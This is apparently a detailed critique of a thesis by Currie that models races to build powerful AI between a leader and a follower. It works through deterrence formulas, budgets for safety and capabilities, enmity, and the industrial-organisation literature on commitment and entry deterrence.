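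Currie offers no evidence for rising risk and seems to have chosen a square for convenience. Slides by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) on *Existential Risk and Growth* suggest when rising risk might be realistic. In them, risk depends on the speed of technological progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, as in Jones's work, a given series of discoveries is equally dangerous however quickly people make them. If ζ is above 1, running experiments at the same time is riskier than running them one after another. AI development could be like this if haste leaves developers less time to learn from one system before they build the next.

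For this version, the thesis gives the indifference point as

a_NE = −ln(1 − b)/(2σΔ) − Δ/2.

This does not follow from the payoffs in the rest of the thesis, where the loser gets a fraction of the winner's consumption. It does follow if the loser gets a fraction 1 − b of the winner's utility, as in Armstrong's model. If u is the winner's utility, the follower is then indifferent when

u × e^(−σ(a+Δ)²) = (1 − b) × u × e^(−σa²).

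The u on each side cancels. Taking logarithms gives σ(2aΔ + Δ²) = −ln(1 − b), and solving for a gives the formula in the thesis.

When u cancels, the growth rate and the value of life also drop out of the formula, so it describes rising risk with no wealth effect. Growth therefore has no effect on a_NE here, whereas it slows the leader down in the original model. Currie says that this version seems to behave much like the original, but that can't be true for growth.

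Without the wealth effect, the leader's speed would not deter the follower in the original model. If the loser gets a fraction 1 − b of the winner's utility, where b is the enmity, and survival is e^(−σa), the follower is indifferent when e^(−σΔ) = 1 − b. This condition depends on the gap, Δ, but not on the leader's pace, a. With an enmity of 0.3, the follower races unless the gap is at least 36, however fast the leader is. In Armstrong's model, speed deters even though nobody gets richer, because each unit of speed reduces the chance of survival by a fixed amount. With a gap of 0.2, overtaking a completely safe leader reduces the follower's chance of survival by a fifth, and overtaking a leader with a safety level of 0.4 reduces it by half.

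If we keep the thesis's usual payoffs and change only the survival function, both effects occur. Setting σ to 0.000125 keeps the social optimum at 40 and makes one more unit of pace there as dangerous as before. With an enmity of 0.3 and a gap of 1.8, the leader then needs a pace of about 64 instead of 140. Survival is 60%, compared with 82% at the social optimum.

Most of this deterrence comes from rising risk. When the leader speeds up from 40 to 64, the follower would lose 2.9% of its chance of survival by overtaking, up from 1.8%, an increase of more than half. The utility at stake rises by about a quarter, from 10 to 12.4. If Currie is right that risk rises in this way, the main model probably overestimates the harm a leader must do to deter a close follower.

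### A poorer follower

So far the leader and the follower have started out equally rich. If caution depends on wealth, a poorer follower should be harder to deter. Jones makes a similar point about people in the poorest countries, who would accept larger gambles on AI because they have more to gain from higher living standards.

Currie adds this to the model by setting the leader's starting consumption to 1 and the follower's to c₂. This lowers the follower's utility by −ln(c₂) at every pace, so the leader has to go faster by −ln(c₂)/g to make the follower equally cautious. If the follower starts with half the leader's consumption, the leader has to go about 7 units faster.

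Currie then links poverty to the capability gap, but is "not 100% sure" about this step. Currie defines the gap, Δ, as the advantage in capability that would raise the follower's consumption to the leader's level, so c₂ × e^(gΔ) = 1. The term −ln(c₂)/g then equals Δ, so the indifference point rises by Δ. This makes little difference when the gap is narrow. At a gap of 1.8, the follower consumes 84% as much as the leader, and the leader's pace rises from 140 to 142. The gap that restores the social optimum rises from 3.6 to 3.8.

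A wider gap now makes overtaking more dangerous but also makes the follower poorer and more desperate. The second effect can win if the gap is very wide. With an enmity of 0.9, the formulas give:

| Capability gap (Δ) | Follower's starting consumption (leader = 100%) | Leader's pace if both are equally rich | Leader's pace if the follower is poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 182 | 192 |
| 20 | 14% | 67 | 87 |
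| 30 | 5% | 40 | 59 |
| 48 | 0.8% | 40 | 48 |
| 60 | 0.2% | 40 | 51 |

If the developers are equally rich, a gap of 26 is enough to restore the social optimum. If the follower is poorer, no gap is enough, and once the gap passes about 48, the leader has to speed up again as it widens. If enmity is 0.3, the leader can stay at the social optimum until the gap reaches about 94, when the follower consumes less than 0.01% as much as the leader.

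No real race has a gap as large as 94, where the reversal occurs. According to Jones, living standards in the United States are about 50 times those in the least developed countries, which would correspond to a gap of 39. The reversal is also an artefact of the utility function. Beyond a gap of 60, the follower's starting utility is negative, which means its people would be better off dead.

Currie suggests that a very poor follower might also race just to make the leader use more AI, because it wants the growth. With an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 48, a follower that was certain to lose would still want the leader to go at a pace of 111, far above the 48 needed to deter it.

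It is not clear that the follower's poverty should change the leader's pace. The formula assumes that the follower remains poorer by the same factor whether it wins or loses. But under the original rules, a loser gets a fraction 1 − b of the winner's consumption, however poor it was before. A follower that wins has gone Δ faster than the leader, and if this brings growth, its consumption reaches c₂ × e^(g(a+Δ)) = e^(ga), which is what the leader would have had. Both payoffs are then the same as for an equally rich follower, and the extra Δ disappears. Since the extra growth only lets the follower catch up, this would also justify the assumption that its extra speed doesn't make it richer than the leader would have been, which is questionable when both start equally rich.

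### Companies and states

A wealth effect requires each extra dollar to be worth less to the follower as it gets richer. Jones notes that if utility is linear, so that every dollar is worth the same, a year of life is worth one year of consumption at any level of wealth. Similarly, the size of the prize doesn't affect the choice of a company that maximises its expected profits. If winning is worth W and losing is worth (1 − b)W, then W cancels and the company is indifferent when e^(−σΔ) = 1 − b.

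The leader's speed therefore does not deter such a company in the main model. With an enmity of 0.3, the company gives up only if the gap is at least 36. That is ten times the gap at which a society with log utility lets the leader stay at the social optimum. If the company expects losing the race to leave it worse off by 90% of the prize, the gap has to be 230.

Rising risk could still deter a company, and the thesis's formula for e^(−σa²) happens to describe this case correctly. But with σ = 0.000125, an enmity of 0.3 and a gap of 1.8, deterrence would require the leader to set a pace of about 790, which nobody would survive.

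The people who run companies could die too, and many of them are already rich. Whether this would make them cautious depends on their utility function. With log utility, a founder who consumes $4 million a year (100 times the American average that Jones uses) would accept up to a 6% risk of death to double that consumption, but with γ = 2 the limit is below 0.1%. Even with γ = 2, a founder might race for reasons other than consumption, such as status or a belief that rivals would be more reckless.

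The wealth effect is more plausible for states, at least if their governments care about how long and how well their citizens live. Currie suggests it may help explain why there is less violence than in earlier centuries, since richer people are less willing to risk everything in a war. That may be part of the explanation, but rich countries have also built and kept nuclear weapons.

In the online discussion of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), an early draft of the work with Trammell, Carl Shulman objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to develop dangerous technology however much they consume. This is a serious problem for deterrence through wealth. If defeated, such a country expects to lose its independence and perhaps its safety, along with some of its consumption. If the value of those things grows with the value of the future, a richer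 future makes defeat worse by as much as it makes a catastrophe worse. The leader could still deter such a country by making overtaking more dangerous or defeat less frightening, but promising more growth would not help.

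## Separate budgets for safety and capabilities

Real developers can spend separately on speed and on safety, which the one-choice models rule out. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers can buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, but they all choose at the same time and none can leave the race. Currie's second model has a leader that moves first and a follower that can give up, so we can ask how far one kind of spending can replace the other as a deterrent.

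### What each budget buys

The developers in this model are countries. Each has a yearly output of 1, which it divides between consumption c, safety spending x and capability spending k:

c = 1 − x − k.

Capability spending pays for computing power, or compute. The first developer to accumulate an amount K of it gets powerful AI and wins. The price of compute starts at p₀ and falls at a rate w, and each developer pays μ times that price. In year t, a developer that spends a fraction k of its output Y therefore buys kY/(μp₀e^(−wt)) units. Adding up these purchases until they reach K gives the arrival time:

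T(k) = ln(1 + μτ/k)/w, where τ = Kwp₀/Y.

The constant τ measures how hard powerful AI is to build. Currie chooses it so that AI arrives in about 7 years if the leader spends 2% of its output on capabilities, and in about 5 years if it spends 4%. Doubling the budget saves only two years because compute gets cheaper over time, and a faster developer has to buy more of it at the earlier, higher prices.

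Gan's arrival formula has almost the same form, but with diminishing returns to research compute. Halving a laboratory's research share in Gan's model delays arrival by 23%, from 18 months to 22.1, while halving capability spending from 4% to 2% in Currie's model delays it by 36%. If Gan's figure is closer to the truth, capability spending is a weaker deterrent than it looks in Currie's model, because the leader gains less speed from the same spending.

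Safety spending raises the survival probability:

S(x, T) = 1 − (1 − φ)δ₀ − φδ₀e^(−αX^λT), where X = x/x̄.

- δ₀ is the risk of catastrophe if nobody spends anything on safety.
- φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove.
- α is the effectiveness of safety spending, and x̄ is a constant that only rescales α.
- λ is below 1, so doubling the number of people who work on safety at the same time less than doubles their progress.

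The arrival time T appears in the exponent because safety work accumulates, so a developer can become safer by spending more or by taking longer. With λ = 0.8, doubling the time doubles the exponent, while doubling the spending multiplies it by 1.74, so a proportional increase in time helps slightly more than the same increase in spending.

The shape of this function comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), which considers a society without a rival. Jones's baseline is a one-off risk of 1%, half of which is removable, and he assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Even with this low risk, the best policy in his model is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for a decade. In a Stanford GSB (2026) article, he more cautiously says the right amount is at least 1% of American GDP, which he calls "way bigger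 than anything we're spending now".

Currie sets both δ₀ and φ to 0.9. The survival probability is then 10% with no safety spending and cannot exceed 91%, however much a developer spends. This world is far more dangerous than Jones's baseline, and more dangerous than most AI researchers expect. In the survey he cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

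The full baseline is:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Risk without safety spending | 0.9 |
| φ | Share of the risk that spending can remove | 0.9 |
| ξ | Effectiveness of safety spending | 0.5 |
| λ | Returns to a larger safety budget | 0.8 |
| γ | How quickly extra consumption loses its value | 1.5 |
| ρ | Yearly rate at which people discount the future | 0.01 |
| G | Yearly growth once AI arrives | 0.2 |
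| b | Enmity | 0.3 |
| μ₂ | Follower's compute cost (leader's cost = 1) | 1.6 |
| τ | Difficulty of building powerful AI | 0.17 |

Currie gives no values for α, x̄, w and ū, so nobody can reproduce the thesis's plots from this table alone. The arrival times of 7 and 5 years imply that w is about 0.325, so the price of compute halves roughly every two years. With γ = 1.5, utility is u(c) = ū − 2/√c, and setting ū to 8 makes a year of life worth six years of consumption, as in the one-choice model. The calculations below use these values of w and ū. The effectiveness α is harder to determine because the table lists ξ instead and the draft doesn't explain how to convert between them.

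A planner without a rival would choose x and k to maximise

u(c)h + S(x, T)DV.

Here h = (1 − e^(−ρT))/ρ is the discounted number of years until AI arrives, D = e^(−ρT) is the discount on everything that comes afterwards, and V is the value of a safe future with AI:

V = 1/((1 − γ)(ρ − (1 − γ)G)) + ū/ρ.

At baseline, V is about 782, while living at today's standard forever without AI would be worth 600. Safe AI is therefore worth 30% more than no AI, and people would be better off without AI if the probability of surviving it were below about 77%.

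### A leader that moves first

In this Stackelberg game, the leader picks a capabilities budget, k₁, and a safety budget, x₁, and the follower sees both before deciding whether to race. To match the leader's arrival time, the follower has to buy compute at the same rate, which costs it μ₂k₁. At baseline, if the leader spends 4% of its output on capabilities, a follower that races has to spend just over 6.4%.

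Both developers in this model begin with no compute, so the capability gap is a difference in cost, not a head start. Currie bases the value of 1.6 on the United States' compute advantage over China. This is a loose match, because a country can own more compute without paying less for it.

A follower that gives up spends nothing on capabilities or safety and consumes its whole output, because a loser's spending has no effect on the outcome. This is more realistic than the simultaneous races described earlier, where the follower had to stay level with the leader to be deterred. It requires that the follower can see the leader's budgets and that the leader cannot change them after the follower gives up.

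### How safe the leader has to be

If the follower races, it chooses a safety budget x₂ and has c₂ = 1 − x₂ − μ₂k₁ left to consume. Its payoffs are

- u(c₂)h + S(x₂, T)DV if it races, and
- u(1)h + (1 − b)S(x₁, T)DV if it loses.

Setting these equal and solving for the leader's survival probability S(x₁, T) gives the lowest value that deters the follower, which Currie calls S_target:

S_target = [S(x₂, T) − (u(1) − u(c₂))h/(DV)] / (1 − b).

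The subtracted term is what the follower saves by not racing, converted into survival probability. It is tiny at baseline. Suppose the leader spends 4% on capabilities and a racing follower would spend 6.4% on compute and 10% on safety. Giving up that sixth of its consumption for five years would be only as bad for the follower as a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the probability of survival, because the future after AI is worth so much more than the few years before it.

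Currie describes capability spending as a way to make racing more expensive, but the expense hardly affects the follower's decision. Ignoring it, the leader can deter the follower if the probability that the leader's AI is safe is at least roughly S(x₂, T)/(1 − b), where S(x₂, T) is the probability that the follower's AI would be safe and b is the enmity. With an enmity of 0.3, the leader's AI has to be about 1.43 times as likely to be safe as the follower's.

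Survival can't exceed 91%, so there is a limit to what safety spending can achieve. If the follower could race and still have a survival probability above 64%, the leader would need more than 91% to deter it. The limit depends on enmity:

| Enmity (b) | How many times safer the leader must be | Highest follower survival it can deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 46% |
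| 0.9 | 10 | 9% |

With an enmity of 0.9, safety spending cannot deter anyone, since a follower that spent nothing on safety would still have a 10% chance of survival.

### Trading one budget against the other

For each level of capability spending there is a smallest safety budget that deters, and together these pairs form a curve. To see its shape, suppose that the follower has a fixed safety budget, just large enough to remove half of the removable risk if AI arrives in 6.9 years. The formulas then give:

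| Leader's capability spending (k₁) | Years until AI | Follower's survival if it races | Survival the leader must offer | Leader's safety budget (follower's = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.9 | 64% | Over 91% | Impossible |
| 1% | 8.9 | 58% | 82% | 3.2 |
| 2% | 6.9 | 51% | 72% | 2.5 |
| 4% | 5.1 | 42% | 61% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 31% | 45% | 2.1 |

A leader that develops AI slowly gives the follower time to make its own AI safe, so the leader needs a much safer AI to deter the follower. The leader can cut its capability spending from 10% to 4% of output if it raises its safety budget by only about 6%. Cutting capability spending from 2% to 1% requires about a quarter more safety spending, and at 0.5% no safety budget is large enough.

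The leader wants to go slowly because its chance of survival falls from 82% at the top of the table to 45% at the bottom. It therefore reduces k₁ until the extra safety spending would cut its consumption too much, which happens slightly above the smallest k₁ that can deter the follower. This is the equilibrium Currie describes.

Both budgets can then be larger than a planner would choose. The leader spends more on capabilities because moving slowly would encourage the follower to race. It may also have to spend more on safety than it would otherwise choose at that speed. A racing follower has the same reasons as the leader to care about survival, so it would choose a level of safety similar to the leader's own preferred level, and the leader has to be 1.43 times safer than that. The overall risk is still higher than at the social optimum because safety spending has less time to reduce it.

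Currie illustrates the choice with the United States and China, both close to building powerful AI and both trying to be as safe as they can while still winning. If the United States advanced slowly, it would have to spend a very large amount on safety to keep China from overtaking it. Spending heavily on capabilities and only a little on safety would also deter China, but at a higher risk to everyone. The United States does best by spending moderately on both, so that China could still overtake it but would find the cost and risk too high. Currie finds it plausible that China would demand extra safety measures in exchange for not racing.

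In the table, faster capability spending deters only because it leaves less time for safety work. Gan's calculations suggest that a larger safety budget does not easily make up for lost time. In his scenario, when three laboratories race through the last stage of development in 18 months, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If every laboratory has to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the chance falls only to 53.6%. If they keep safety at 5% but follow a common rule that stretches the stage to 69 months, it falls to 4.1%. Half of the baseline safety learning in Gan's model happens without any dedicated compute, which favours time over spending. Even so, his results make it doubtful that a fast leader could reassure a follower just by adding to its safety budget.

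Gan also includes a danger that Currie leaves out. A developer that slows down may keep risky systems in use for longer, and if it learns little about safety in the meantime, the delay makes a catastrophe more likely. A slow leader would then need an even larger safety budget to deter a follower.

The draft's main text misstates which safety budget the leader picks. It gives the smaller of x\*, the budget the leader would choose without a rival, and x_cross, the budget that makes the follower indifferent. The leader should pick the larger, as a formal proposition in the appendix correctly states for fixed k₁. If the leader would like to spend 5% on safety but needs 8% to deter the follower, choosing the smaller budget would let the follower win.

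Currie also assumes that a racing follower overtakes by the smallest possible margin. This is true only if going any faster would make the follower worse off, which depends on the shape of its payoff as a function of k₂. Currie could not prove algebraically that the payoff has the required shape, and leaves this to be checked numerically for each set of parameters.

### How much a racing follower would spend

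The table holds the follower's safety budget fixed, but in the model the follower chooses the budget that is best for it. With the baseline values, this budget is very large. V is worth 130 years of life at today's standard, so it is worth enduring a few years of hardship for better odds of reaching it.

If the leader spends 2% of its output on capabilities, a follower could match it with 3.2%, spend two-thirds of its output on safety and live on the remaining 30%. Over seven years, this sacrifice is only as bad for it as a fall of 1.5 percentage points in its chance of survival. To deter such a follower, the leader would have to spend at least 1.6 times as much on safety, which is more than everything it produces. The same is true if the leader spends 4% on capabilities, however effective safety spending is. So if ū is 8, the leader can't deter the follower with the capability budgets that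 Currie uses for calibration.

Deterrence becomes possible only once the leader spends more than about a third of its output on capabilities. The follower pays 1.6 times as much for compute, so matching the leader at that level starts to reduce its safety budget. If the leader spends 43% on capabilities, it has 57% left, while a follower racing to match it would have 31%. Without the difference in cost, both would have the same amount left for safety, and the leader could not be 1.43 times safer than the follower at any level of spending that left people something to live on.

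A full solution needs a value for α. One possibility is to follow Jones's definition of ξ, so that spending an entire year's output on safety within that year would remove half of the removable risk. Solving the model numerically on this assumption gives roughly:

| Leader's choice | Capability spending | Safety spending | Years until AI | Survival | Leader's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
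| No rival (social optimum) | 0.3% | 51% | 12 | 90% | 685 |
| Deter the follower | 43% | 55% | 1 | 39% | 294 |
| Let the follower win | 0% | 0% | 12 to 13 | 90% | 507 |

If nobody ever built AI, expected utility would be 600.

The leader that deters the follower spends more on both safety and capabilities than the planner, as Currie says. But it leaves people with only 2% of today's consumption, which is worse than being dead under the utility function. No country would do this, so we can't use the baseline to decide how much a real leader should spend. Currie may have used other values of the missing parameters for the plots.

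The extreme numbers come from combining a 90% risk with a very valuable future. Jones finds heavy safety spending worthwhile even at a 1% risk, so it is unsurprising that people facing a 90% risk would spend half their output or more.

A more general problem is that the leader would rather lose, as it would with a narrow lead in the one-choice model. In this example, the leader gets 507 by letting the follower win and only 294 by deterring it, although Currie says it is clear that the leader will always play to win because of its compute advantage. If the leader doesn't compete, the follower has no rival to race and develops AI almost as carefully as a planner would. The leader does better by losing 30% of that future's value than by winning a race with a 39% chance of survival.

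Whether the leader prefers to win depends on how well safety spending works. If spending one year's output on safety removed over 99% of the removable risk, the leader would prefer to win. Its survival probability would be just over 80%, although it would still have to spend more than half of its output on capabilities.

A leader with a larger cost advantage can deter the follower with less spending. If the follower paid 3 times as much for compute as the leader instead of 1.6 times, the leader in the example could deter it by spending about 20% of its output on capabilities, and survival would rise from 39% to about 63%. Currie likewise finds that outcomes improve as μ₂ rises and concludes that the United States should not sell chips to China.

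In Jensen and colleagues' model, making compute cheap enough for one developer brings the chance of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to 100%, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can focus on safety. But a small subsidy can make the outcome less safe if higher performance makes a system harder to secure, because the subsidised developer uses its cheaper compute partly to increase performance. This cannot happen in Currie's model, where every developer stops at the same amount of compute, K, and a system of that size is equally hard to secure whoever builds it.

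In their model, no developer can leave the race, so it does not show at what point a rival would give up. They suggest adding entry and exit as an extension.

### What losing costs the follower

The result above depends more on the definition of enmity than on either budget. In the two-budget model, an enmity of 0.3 reduces the loser's utility from the entire future after AI by 30%, whereas in Currie's one-choice model it reduces the loser's consumption by 30%. At baseline, the utility loss is about 235 units, as much as 39 years of life at today's standard provides.

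If we apply the consumption definition to the model with two budgets, the loss almost vanishes. An economy that grows by 20% a year soon makes everyone so rich that 30% less consumption hardly matters when γ is 1.5. The future would be worth 778 to the loser and 782 to the winner, a difference of about half a percent.

The follower would then accept defeat even if the leader kept to the social optimum. With the same assumption about α as before, racing would be worth about 684 to the follower and losing about 692, because a loser gets a safe AI without spending half of its output on safety for 12 years. The leader would also do slightly better by losing than by winning. Each developer would want the other to build the safe AI, so there would be no race to deter.

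With an enmity of 0.3, deterrence can therefore require no sacrifice from the leader or a ruinous one, depending on whether the loser's loss is defined in consumption or utility. The recovery of Japanese income, on which Currie bases the number, supports the consumption definition. The utility definition fits a rival that fears conquest, the kind of rival a leader would most need to deter. Currie keeps the baseline value at 0.3 when the definition changes, but does not discuss the change.

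Under the utility definition, the leader in the example could keep to the social optimum only if the follower would lose less than about 1.6% of the future's value by losing the race. A smaller reduction in enmity would still help. If enmity fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader could deter with 19% of its output on capabilities instead of 43%, and the chance of survival would rise from 39% to 65%. The leader would gain about as much if the follower's compute cost rose from 1.6 to 3 times the leader's.

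The leader might also share some of its discoveries with a follower that agrees to leave the race, as in a model by Stafford and Trager that Jensen and colleagues describe. The leader has a reason to do this only if it is far enough ahead in capability, since sharing narrows its lead.

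## Commitment, visibility and belief

In Currie's two-budget model, the follower sees exactly what the leader spends on safety and capabilities, and the leader can't change either budget once the follower has given up. Real developers revise their plans and keep much of their work secret, so a leader's spending deters a follower only if the follower can find out about it and expects it to last.

### Spending that the leader can't take back

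Economists have studied this problem in ordinary markets, where an established firm, the incumbent, wants to keep out a possible competitor, the entrant. The same logic applies to a race. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and a follower must pay 20 to take part and has a 30% chance of winning. Its expected gain from racing is 10. If the leader buys enough computing power to cut the follower's chance to 15%, the follower would expect to lose 5 by racing, so it stays out.

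Merely announcing the purchase would not have this effect. If the computing power costs 20 and the leader buys it first, the follower stays out and the leader ends up with 80, which is better than the 70 it could expect from a race it has a 70% chance of winning. But if the leader only announces the purchase and the follower enters anyway, buying would raise the leader's chance of winning from 70% to 85%. That increase is worth 15, less than the 20 it costs, so the leader would no longer want to buy. The follower can work this out, so it races. It would stay out only if it were more than two-thirds sure that the leader would buy.

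The purchase can be a commitment even if the leader could recover some of the money. If the leader could resell the equipment after the follower entered, it would still keep the equipment at any resale price below 15, meaning the equipment had lost more than a quarter of its value.

Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that factories deter entrants partly because they are irreversible. An incumbent with enough capacity can make entry unprofitable, even if some of that capacity stands idle before anyone enters. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, considered how an incumbent's earlier decisions can change what an entrant expects to happen after it enters. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* explain Dixit's 1980 model, which corrects Spence's. In this model, the incumbent can add capacity after entry but can't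 get rid of any, and its threat to use that capacity deters entrants only if it would really carry out the threat.

For example, suppose the price of a product is 120 minus the total number of units that two firms make. Each unit costs 30 to produce, plus 30 for the capacity to produce it. If no entrant threatened, the incumbent would build capacity for 30 units. If it builds capacity for 36 instead and uses all of it, an entrant would make only 12 units and earn 144 before entry costs, so any entrant with an entry cost of 144 or more stays out. A capacity of 50 deters no better than a capacity of 40, because after entry the incumbent would produce only 40 units and leave the rest idle. The entrant would then earn 100 before entry costs, so no amount of capacity keeps out an entrant with an entry cost below 100.

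A leader's data centres deter a follower in the same limited way. If the leader, when challenged, would use half of its computing power to develop AI faster and keep renting the other half to customers, only the first half discourages the follower.

Incumbents seem to build capacity for deterrence less often than the theory suggests. Chemical producers, for instance, rarely built spare capacity to keep entrants out. One reason to expect more deterrent building in AI is that data centres take a long time to build. In the model in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Kovenock and colleagues, 1995), capacity deters entry because firms need time to build it.

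### When to spend more and when to spend less

Fudenberg and Tirole showed in 1984 that spending more is sometimes the wrong way to deter. Ellison explains their argument in *Strategic Investment*, a set of MIT lecture slides. An investment makes the incumbent "tough" if it lowers the profit an entrant can expect, and "soft" if it raises that profit. Cutting production costs makes the incumbent tough, while advertising that enlarges the whole market makes it soft. An incumbent that wants to deter entry should therefore spend more than it otherwise would on cutting costs, and less on such advertising.

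Capability spending is clearly tough. Safety spending is harder to classify because a follower that stays out of an AI race benefits from the leader's safety, whereas an entrant that stays out of an ordinary market gets nothing from the incumbent. Safety spending can therefore deter a follower even if it doesn't make racing less attractive. But if the follower can copy the leader's safety techniques, racing also becomes safer for the follower. Safety spending is then partly soft, and a leader that cares only about deterrence has a reason to spend less on safety or keep the results secret.

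The advice changes if the leader can't keep the follower out at an acceptable cost. In some markets, each firm responds to a more aggressive rival by becoming more aggressive itself. Ellison's slides show that an incumbent that expects entry in such a market should invest less in becoming a tougher competitor, to avoid provoking the entrant. An AI race can work like this. In Currie's one-choice model, a follower that still intends to overtake the leader has to go faster when the leader does, so capability spending that fails to deter the follower only makes the winner's AI more dangerous.

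A leader has less reason for restraint when it has many potential rivals. In *Aggressive leaders*, Etro (2006) finds that when the number of firms isn't fixed, a leader should overinvest in anything that makes its own production more profitable at the margin, such as cost reduction. But firms in that model can harm one another only by taking business, so the result can't settle how aggressive an AI leader should be.

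### Small leads and leapfrogging

Sunk spending matters less if the leader can watch the follower and respond. In a race for a prize of 60 where each month of work costs 5, suppose the leader needs four more months and the follower needs five. Finishing will cost the leader only 20, so it will certainly finish. If the follower keeps going, it will pay for the work and get nothing, so it should stop now. The leader can then work at whatever speed it likes.

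*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that under some conditions an arbitrarily small head start makes rivals drop out. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) finds that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition otherwise affects the winner only in the first stage of the race. Who wins depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress.

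This is much more encouraging than Currie's main example, where a leader with a narrow lead has to go at three and a half times the socially optimal pace. The results differ because Currie's leader can't speed up after seeing what the follower does. If it could, it would match any attempt to overtake rather than lose, so the follower would gain nothing by trying. The leader could then stay at the social optimum even with a narrow lead.

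This argument fails if the follower can pass the leader before the leader has time to respond. In the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower leapfrogs when its expected time to discovery falls below the leader's. This can happen if research advances in large steps, or if firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay. The delay is a serious problem in AI, because a company can use a system internally long before releasing it. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that races in secret can build a lasting lead before its rival finds out.

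Large steps change the follower's decision. Suppose the leader needs one more breakthrough, the follower needs two, and each is equally likely to make the next one. The follower wins only if it makes the next two, a 25% chance. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 20, racing is worth 5 on average, so the follower stays in. If it needs three breakthroughs, its chance falls to 12.5% and it gives up. A lead of one breakthrough is therefore not enough to make the follower give up, although a lead of one month was enough in the race without luck.

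*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models races in which luck matters and both competitors keep adjusting their efforts. In its main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort increases as the gap between them narrows. This suggests that a follower that is losing ground will gradually reduce its effort. The follower in such a race spends money that it loses if the leader wins. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a developer goes faster by making its AI more dangerous, which harms the developer only if it wins. The likely loser therefore has the weakest reason to be careful, so a follower could cut its spending as it falls behind and still become more reckless.

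### How credible each budget is

Data centres work fairly well as a commitment. A rival can estimate the size of a large one from its land, power use and suppliers. The investment is also hard to reverse, because the buildings and power connections have few other uses and the chips lose value quickly. In Currie's model, the price of compute falls by about 28% a year. In the earlier example, a leader that bought equipment for 20 could resell it for only about 14.5 a year later, a price already low enough that the leader would rather keep the equipment.

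Falling prices also weaken the commitment over time, because after two years a follower could buy the same computing power for about half of what the leader paid. To keep deterring the follower, the leader has to keep buying, and the follower has to expect that it will. The follower also learns little from a data centre about the leader's research methods, or about how much of the computing power is going into new models.

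Safety is harder to demonstrate because the follower cares about the probability that the leader's AI will be safe, which it can't learn from the leader's budget. The leader may not know this probability either. Safety spending is also easier to reverse, because a company can reassign its safety researchers and their computers to capabilities within days. But it keeps what they have already discovered, so past safety research is a better commitment than a promise of more testing.

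A leader that would suffer from a catastrophe wants some safety for itself, so the follower can count on that much safety spending. The follower has reason to doubt any extra spending that the leader adds only to persuade it to give up. In Currie's two-budget model, the leader may need this extra spending because its AI has to be about 1.43 times as likely to be safe as the follower's.

The follower may need to be very confident that the leader will keep its promise. In the earlier example of the follower's decision, a safe victory is worth 10 to the follower and its own AI is 75% likely to be safe, so racing is worth 7.5. Losing is worth 7.6 if the leader keeps a promise of 95% safety, but only 6.8 if safety drops to 85% after the follower has disbanded its programme. The follower should therefore give up only if it is at least 87.5% sure that the leader will keep the promise.

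A leader with no other rivals might slow down, making its AI safer than it had promised. The follower has more reason to worry about a leader that still has another rival.

Leaks can also undermine deterrence. If some of the leader's safety work reaches this follower and makes its AI 85% likely to be safe, racing is worth 8.5, and even a fully credible safety level of 95% from the leader no longer deters it. The follower would race if its AI were more than 76% likely to be safe. But the leak also reduces the chance of catastrophe if the follower overtakes, from 25% to 15%. A leader that mainly wants to avoid a catastrophe might share its safety work even though doing so keeps the follower in the race.

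Sharing can also remove the reason to race. In Gan's model, laboratories slow to the pace they would choose together if they make all of their research public, which makes sense because a finding that everyone has gives nobody a lead. Real publication falls short of this because it is delayed, laboratories keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals. Gan distinguishes publication from monitoring how much computing power each laboratory devotes to safety, which reveals no findings. Such monitoring would be more useful to a leader that wants to deter, since it could show the follower that the safety spending is real without helping it to race, though it would not show whether the spending was working.

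Monitoring makes safety spending more visible, but a leader can still cut that spending. A contract with a penalty could help. In an example from Ellison's slides, a buyer agrees to pay a penalty for switching to a new supplier, which lowers the chance that a competitor enters from 50% to 25% without the incumbent building anything. A leader could similarly agree to pay a large sum if it reduced its safety work, as long as someone outside the company could check and enforce the agreement. As Gan describes it, the White House accord of 2026 commits laboratories to four layers of safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast they develop AI.

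### Showing a rival how far behind it is

A leader that is far ahead seems to have good reason to prove it. Ellison, drawing on work by Milgrom and Roberts, describes how an incumbent can do this when the entrant doesn't know its costs. An incumbent with low costs sets a price so low that it wouldn't be worthwhile for a high-cost firm to copy it, and the entrant concludes that it should stay out. An AI company might send a similar signal by offering a very capable system at a price that a weaker company couldn't match.

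Such signals can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on what they reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which capabilities are public, races in which each state knows only its own, and races in which no state knows even its own. If capabilities become public, the states may discover that they are far apart, in which case both can be careful, or that they are close, in which case both cut safety sharply.

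Their formulas give the average risk of disaster in a race without luck. As in Armstrong's model, each state draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows only its own | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A race is safest when states don't know where they stand, because they then can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would make any difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this case as a lower bound on what states know, since real developers usually have some idea of their own capability.

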